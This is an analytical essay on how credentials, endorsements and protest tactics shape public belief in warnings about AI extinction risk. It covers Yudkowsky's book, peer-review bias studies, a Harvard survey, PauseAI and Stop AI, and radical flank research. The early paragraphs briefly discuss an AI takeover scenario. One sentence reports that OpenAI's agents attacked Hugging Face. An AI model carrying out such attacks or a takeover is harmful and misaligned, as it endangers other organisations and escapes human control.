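Anyone can consider whether China would tolerate an American airstrike on a data center in North Korea, but few readers can say whether training gives an AI system predictable goals. Readers can use a speaker's credentials to judge the steps they can't check themselves. Suppose the argument has three such steps, and a reader thinks an expert would get each one right with probability 0.8 and an amateur with probability 0.6. If the steps are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.8³, or about 51%, for the expert and 0.6³, or about 22%, for the amateur. The ratio between these chances grows with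 the number of steps, so a lack of credentials reduces the credibility of a long argument more than that of a short one.

The reader still has to decide which steps the argument needs. Marcus complains that the book's story of an AI takeover is a series of improbable events. Mowshowitz replies that the AI in the story tries many plans and expects some to fail, so the improbabilities shouldn't simply be multiplied. Yudkowsky told Collier that his case doesn't depend on a sudden leap in AI ability, but she thinks it does.

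Readers who can't judge a technical claim themselves should want a second opinion on it, whether it comes from Yudkowsky or his critics. *Reason*, for example, says that the parts of AI agents that set goals and plan use "traditional, interpretable techniques". This is misleading, because in today's agents the trained model does much of the planning itself.

People can also use Yudkowsky's lack of a degree as a reason not to listen to him at all. This is defensible before they have read his book, since nobody has time to examine every prediction of the end of the world. It is no longer a good reason once they have read the argument. A reviewer who has read the book can say what is wrong with it, and pointing out that Yudkowsky wrote fan fiction doesn't identify a mistake.

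Attacks on Yudkowsky also tend to turn into attacks on everybody who worries about AI. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that people who fear AI have no standard argument for critics to answer, but do have "a central figure" in Yudkowsky. All three work at Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. It makes sense to answer the best-known version of the argument, but refuting it wouldn't refute Bengio, who doesn't claim that doom is nearly certain.

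### Outsiders who were right, and the others

Defenders of an uncredentialed speaker often mention outsiders who turned out to be right. In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist and an outsider in toxicology, argued that industry had raised the lead in Americans' bodies to about 100 times its natural level. Toxicologists with links to the lead industry dismissed him. He was right about the pollution, and the United States began cutting the lead in gasoline in the 1970s.

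Far more outsiders have been wrong. In 2008 Walter Wagner, who had worked in radiation safety, sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Harold Camping, a radio preacher who had trained as a civil engineer, announced that the world would end in 2011. People remember Patterson because he was right and have forgotten most of the others, so a list of outsiders who were right doesn't show how often outsiders are right.

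Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 100 outsiders who predict a disaster understands the subject well. Yudkowsky took advanced AI seriously long before most professors did. If 50% of people who understood the subject would have done so, but only 5% of those who didn't, the probability that he understands it rises from 1% to about 9%. He also predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a "village idiot" and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there. If people who understood the subject were half as likely to make that mistake as those who didn't, the probability falls to about 5%.

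Yudkowsky's doubts about neural networks should hardly affect his credibility. Most AI researchers shared them at the time, as Collier points out, so the mistake doesn't distinguish him from people with doctorates.

Other chemists could repeat Patterson's measurements. Physicists could answer Wagner by pointing out that cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions than the collider's for billions of years without destroying the Earth. Yudkowsky's central claim can't be tested in advance as Patterson's could, and nobody has an answer to it as simple as the one about cosmic rays.

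There is less reason to doubt his sincerity. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that on April Fool's Day 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity wasn't going to solve the problem. He meant most of it, and he posted it more than three years before he had a book on the subject to sell.

Yudkowsky has also turned against his first ambition, as Hinton has against his life's work. Transformer's *Book Review* compares him to a figure from Greek tragedy because his warnings about powerful AI made other people want to build it. Ball reports that Sam Altman called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. This shows that people inside the industry took him seriously, though they reached the opposite conclusion.

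### Borrowed credibility

A speaker without credentials can rely on endorsements from people who have them. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website groups its endorsements under headings such as "Science and Academia" and "National Security". The academic group lists eight people, including the Nobel-winning economist and former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the physicist Max Tegmark. Only two of the eight, Scott Aaronson and Bart Selman, are professors of computer science.

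Many endorsers recommend reading the book without saying that it is right. Bernanke calls it "clearly written and compelling". Suzanne Spaulding, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, says readers needn't agree with the prediction. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who set up the Pentagon's AI center, is skeptical that AI is on course to cause human extinction. Someone who sees "Nobel laureate" on the cover of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may assume that the laureate agrees with the title.

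Publishers ask many eminent people for praise and print only the favorable responses, so the endorsements show that some respectable people liked the book, but not how many disliked it. Shanahan's endorsement is probably the most useful, because he is a skeptic who thinks the proposals deserve serious consideration and has no obvious reason to flatter the authors.

The philosopher Huw Price counts the authors' outsider status in their favor. He writes that they "are not from the AI industry" and have been warning since before it existed in its present form, so they can't be advertising its products. Listeners who distrust AI companies may care more that a messenger has no industry career than that they have a degree.

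Yudkowsky's allies disagree about whether trying to sound respectable works. In its review of the book, Astral Codex Ten describes a dispute between incrementalists, who think a cautious tone keeps academics and officials listening, and MIRI, which thinks the public is tired of careful phrasing and will respond to blunt alarm. Each side believes its sincere view is also the better publicity. Piper says she has no idea who is right.

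### Experiments with names and prizes

Experiments on peer review offer the clearest evidence that an author's name affects how people judge the same text. Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022) sent one finance paper to researchers in the field and received 534 reviews. The paper had two authors, the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and his little-known colleague Sabiou Inoua, so the experimenters could truthfully name either of them. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's.

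The prize lowered rejections by 25 percentage points, and an obscure name raised them by 17. In the older persuasion experiments, by contrast, trusted speakers did no better than unnamed ones. The result also shows that careful reading by experts doesn't remove the messenger effect. But these reviewers were judging a paper's quality, and someone can approve of a paper without changing any belief about the world.

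Computer scientists show a milder version of this bias. For a 2017 conference, Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin had four people review each submission, two of whom could see the authors' names. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favorable recommendation by 1.63 for papers by famous authors and by 1.58 for papers from top universities.

A better-known study is weaker evidence. In 1982 Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted 12 published psychology articles to the journals that had printed them, replacing the original names and prestigious universities with invented ones. Editors or reviewers recognized three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method. But these journals rejected about 80% of all submissions, so they might have turned down most of the nine under the original names too.

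An older experiment is closer to Yudkowsky's situation because it varied how extreme the claim was. In 1966 Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko gave students an essay recommending anywhere from eight hours of sleep a night down to none, and attributed it to either a Nobel-winning physiologist or the director of a YMCA. The essay changed opinions most at three hours when attributed to the director, and at one hour when attributed to the physiologist. If warnings about AI work the same way, Hinton could give a higher figure than 10% and still persuade people, while Yudkowsky's figure may already be so high that it persuades fewer people than a lower one would.

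All four experiments changed a person's prize, fame or employer. None changed only whether he had a degree, which is the complaint about Yudkowsky.

### The Harvard event

On 11 March 2026 Soares presented the book at Harvard University, whose Division of Science and library were among the organizers. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, hosted the event. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered both surveys.

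Respondents chose the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from seven ranges, assuming that companies developed AI largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. The average rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Because the answers were ranges, the median could move only in large jumps, so a modest number of people crossing the 60% line was enough to raise it by 20 points.

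| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | No change | Moved down | Average change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone (including one person who had heard nothing) | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

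Only two people made up the fifth of self-described experts who lowered their estimates, so that result could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have taken more from one of the counterarguments, that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better. The pattern among the others is stronger, but the survey asked about familiarity only after the event. People who had just heard a surprising argument might have decided they had known little about it before, which would make newcomers look easier to persuade than they were.

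The audience had chosen to come and was far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates who were asked about the same statement in a 2024 survey. Another 40 people answered only the survey before the talk, and they may have been less impressed than those who also answered the one after it.

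There was also no control group, so some of the change may have come from answering the questions twice or from wanting to agree with the speaker. Even a perfect measurement of the change would not show whether credentials mattered, because everyone heard the same speaker with the same introduction. But the Harvard event is on video, so researchers could show the talk to a new audience and truthfully tell a random half that Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, never went to high school.

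## Stop AI, PauseAI and the effect of disruptive protest

Few of the people who march against AI claim to be experts on it, and most repeat what experts have told them. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that campaigners gathered outside Downing Street, the British prime minister's office, in September 2026 after Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. Protesters who repeat his estimate add no evidence for it. But protesters also march, fast, block doors and go to jail, and the public may take this as proof that they are sincere or as a sign that they are fanatics.

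### Lawful marches and locked doors

PauseAI and Stop AI use opposite methods. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023 to halt the development of the most advanced AI. The group organizes marches and petitions and lobbies legislators. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest funder. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, leads a separate organization, PauseAI US.

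Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter took part in PauseAI but wanted to break the law in acts of civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. In 2024 they founded Stop AI, which demands a permanent international ban on AI development.

On 22 February 2025, Stop AI members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) reports that police offered them a public sidewalk a few feet away and that they refused to move. One of them, the retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in the city. Stuart Russell, the AI textbook author, testified for her about the dangers of advanced AI. The jury rejected her defense that the blockade was necessary and convicted her of four misdemeanors.

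According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, the judge dismissed one of the four charges against the protester, interference with a business, on free speech grounds. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, seven of which she had to serve, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She went to jail on 14 August 2026. Stop AI had already begun to shift its protests towards City Hall. Around 20 people came to the press conference about her sentence.

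PauseAI attracts larger crowds. Its march in London in February 2026 drew about 300 people at its peak, compared with a few dozen at a protest the previous summer, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. PauseAI organized the February march with Pull the Plug, a new British group that a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion helped set up. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI, and its members interrupt industry events. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that hundreds marched again in London in November. These protests are small by the standards of London or San Francisco.

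### The hunger strikes of September 2025

In September 2025 Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco for about a month. In London, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher who makes videos about AI, fasted outside Google DeepMind, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi stopped on medical advice after about a week, and Sheremet stopped after a little over two weeks. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing more advanced models if the other leading companies did the same.

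Reports disagree about Reichstadter's affiliation. Gazetteer SF attributes the hunger strike outside Anthropic to a Stop AI member. Goldman calls him a cofounder of the group but also quotes its statement that it removed him and Kirchner in 2025. The statement doesn't give a month, so it is unclear whether he belonged to Stop AI while he was fasting. Trazzi acted independently and now leads another campaign, Stop the AI Race. Its San Francisco march in July 2026 drew more than 200 people, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*.

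A year after the hunger strikes, Hassabis supported Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down, which is close to what Trazzi had asked for. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in the meantime, and there is no good evidence that the strikes influenced Hassabis.

### Threats and attacks

In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to shelter in place. Callers had told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people", Goldman reports. Before that, he had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, so no court had tested these allegations. Stop AI says it has always been nonviolent.

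On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, setting fire to a gate. Prosecutors have charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and allege that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill the people inside. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) describes a document found on him that called for killing AI executives and listed names and addresses. His writings also warned of "impending extinction", according to WSLS's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026).

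Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to charges that include attempted murder. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

He had posted on both groups' public forums. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns the attack and says that he posted 34 messages in about two years, held no role and attended no events. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one that they found ambiguous. Stop AI says that he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting.

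Two other incidents concerned data centers. On 6 April somebody fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilor who had supported a local data center, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Gibson and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. Police had made no arrest by late October, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026).

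In September about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at two AI sites in Montreal, and one message read "burn the data centers". iXBT's *В Монреале разгромили офисы двух ИИ-компаний* (2026) reports that police questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her without charge. One of the buildings belonged to Mila, the research institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, who is among the most prominent people asking for AI to slow down.

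According to Exame, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, studied the two April attacks. Its researchers think opposition to AI could become a motive for terrorism, but they found no coordinated campaign and no link between the attackers. Nobody died in either attack.

### Two kinds of radical flank effect

A radical flank effect is a change in support for a movement's moderate groups caused by its most disruptive ones. The effect is positive when the moderates gain support because they look reasonable by comparison, and negative when they lose it because the public blames the whole movement for what the radicals do. The sociologist Herbert Haines wrote about both effects in his 1980s work on the American civil rights movement, whose moderate organizations received more outside money as Black radicals became more active in the 1960s.

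Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff tested how protest affects public opinion in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020). In six experiments, participants learned about protesters who used either mild or extreme methods, in movements ranging from animal rights to opposition to abortion. The researchers called a protest extreme if observers saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking a highway or vandalizing property.

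In all six experiments, people supported the movement less when it used extreme methods, and in five they also became less supportive of its cause. People's earlier views on the issue made little difference. Feinberg and colleagues think observers see the action as immoral, feel less connected to the protesters, stop seeing them as people like themselves and then withdraw their support. The dilemma in the title is that the same actions can also attract attention and put pressure on institutions.

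Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested how radical groups affect support for moderate ones in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one on animal rights and one on climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The researchers kept the description of the moderate group the same, but varied whether the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, and whether it had a radical agenda.

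The moderate group gained support when the other group used radical tactics, because people saw the moderate group as less radical by comparison and identified with it more. A radical agenda did not have this effect, possibly because tactics are easier to tell apart than goals. People can see that a group marches rather than smashing windows, but they may still suspect that it shares the radicals' aims.

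The two papers are compatible because Feinberg and colleagues asked about the movement that used the extreme tactics, while Simpson and colleagues asked about a separate group that didn't. A positive flank effect therefore seems to depend on whether the public can tell the groups apart.

Markus Ostarek, Simpson, Cathy Rogers and James Ozden (2024) looked for the effect outside the laboratory in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. In November 2022 activists from Just Stop Oil, a British group opposed to new oil and gas projects, spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. The polling company YouGov interviewed about 1,400 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental charity, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to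 become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Overall support for climate policy did not change.

This is weaker evidence than an experiment because nobody randomly assigned people to hear about the motorway protest. For example, someone who started following the news that week might have noticed both groups. The 2.6-point rise is also small, about 37 people in a sample of that size.

Violent protest may have a different effect. Omar Wasow (2020) compared American counties close to Black-led protests in the 1960s. Nonviolent protests tended to increase the Democratic share of the presidential vote, and protests in which the protesters used violence tended to reduce it. He estimated that the violent protests of 1968 moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans. This doesn't refute Simpson and colleagues, because Wasow measured how people voted and they measured support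 for a moderate group. But it is a reason to doubt that a movement gains overall from its violent members.

### From climate protest to AI protest

No published experiment or poll appears to have measured how protests about AI affect belief in the danger or support for moderate groups. The closest evidence is PauseAI's count of volunteer sign-ups. *Pull the plug*, an article that the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva reposted without naming its origin, reports that sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack and reached 681 in the week that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. News about AI can evidently send people to PauseAI without any blockade. These are the group's own figures, and they cover people who wanted to join, not the wider public.

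By the time of the M25 protests, climate change had been in the news for decades, and about four in five British adults told government surveys that they were concerned about it, so Just Stop Oil was unlikely to change many people's minds about whether the climate was warming. Worry about AI is also widespread, but it is newer, and few voters rank it among their most important issues. The source of a message tends to matter most to people without an opinion, so hearing the argument for the first time through a protest, such as one where activists chain a door shut, might affect opinions on AI more than it would on climate change, in either direction.

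Friends of the Earth had been active in Britain for half a century, so people could easily distinguish it from the motorway protesters. PauseAI is a few years old, its name is much like Stop AI's, and the founders of Stop AI came from PauseAI. After the attack on Altman's home, some commentators called the suspect a "PauseAI activist". The public may not distinguish the two groups well enough for the more moderate PauseAI to benefit.

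Stop AI may have one advantage over climate protesters who block motorways, because people might find its protests fairer, even though both kinds are illegal. Padlocking OpenAI's door mainly inconveniences OpenAI, whereas blocking a motorway inconveniences thousands of drivers who have nothing to do with oil.

Simpson and colleagues found that one group's radical tactics can make other groups in the same movement seem more moderate, but that a radical agenda doesn't have this effect. If this also holds for AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide ban doesn't make Bengio's position sound moderate, because a ban is an agenda, not a tactic. Stop AI has both a radical agenda and radical tactics, so an experiment on AI would need to vary the two separately, as Simpson and colleagues did.

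### Sacrifice as evidence

Kaufmyn's week in jail, like resigning before shares vest, is a sacrifice that makes it hard to argue that she doesn't believe what she says. It is weaker evidence that AI is dangerous, because she has no access to unreleased models and has made similar sacrifices for other causes. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* reports that she had gone to jail before over nuclear weapons and international conflicts. Reichstadter had also climbed a bridge in Washington in 2022 to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. People who make sacrifices for several causes are more likely than most to make one for a mistaken cause.

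Suppose, with invented numbers, that a committed activist would risk jail over AI with probability 0.3 if the danger is real and 0.25 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so a listener who thought the danger was 10% likely to be real should raise that to about 12% after seeing the activist take the risk. The ratio would be higher for someone who had never protested before and gave up a career in AI to do it.

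Some organizers have relevant knowledge. Maxime Fournes, who heads PauseAI Global, is a former deep learning engineer. The judgment of organizers like him deserves more weight than an ordinary marcher's, but protesting doesn't add to their knowledge.

Listeners also have to notice the sacrifice and see it as one. A hunger strike harms only the person fasting, so it avoids most of what made people reject extreme protest in Feinberg's experiments. But it can still look extreme, and someone who thinks AI is harmless may see a hunger striker as unwell rather than sincere. Nobody has tested which reaction is more common. A blockade burdens other people as well as the protester, and the public may find it difficult to admire the protester's sacrifice while resenting the burden on others.

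### From activists' conduct to scientists' warnings

Critics use the conduct of activists against everyone who shares their fear. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalize "young, anxious followers" even if nobody calls for violence. She named Yudkowsky in particular. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) instead treats the protesters' alarm as artificial. These criticisms are in tension, since people who are only pretending to be afraid are unlikely to turn violent out of fear.

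Weiss-Blatt's claim is about the effects of a warning, and it could be true. Someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill his family may conclude that violence is justified. But he could reach that conclusion whether or not the warning was correct, so his attack is almost no evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

PauseAI replies that it gives frightened people something lawful to do, and that without it they would be isolated, with nobody to restrain them. This is plausible, but the attack on Altman's home doesn't support it. If the prosecutors are right, a moderator's warning on one forum and a firm answer on the other were not enough to stop Moreno-Gama. But nobody knows how many other people such groups have calmed down.

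The same statement also overstates expert support by describing concern about the risks of advanced AI as the consensus among the field's foremost experts. Yann LeCun, for one, dismisses the danger. The group wants people to distinguish it from extremists, so it has a particular reason not to exaggerate.

Other researchers place some of the blame on the companies, arguing that describing AI as both inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate (Combs, 2026, *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*). Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that it is easy to conflate people who want regulation with those who want to destroy technology by force. He pointed out that the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 19th century, turned to violence after their concerns were ignored.

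Scientists can make these distinctions harder or easier to see. Russell testified about the danger at Kaufmyn's trial, which is an expert's ordinary role in court. He also said that she "stood up for her beliefs and is being punished", and David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, said she could become "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". Kaufmyn had sat in front of a door and hurt nobody, but critics can now quote professors praising someone convicted of trespassing, and people who dislike the blockade may trust those professors' research less.
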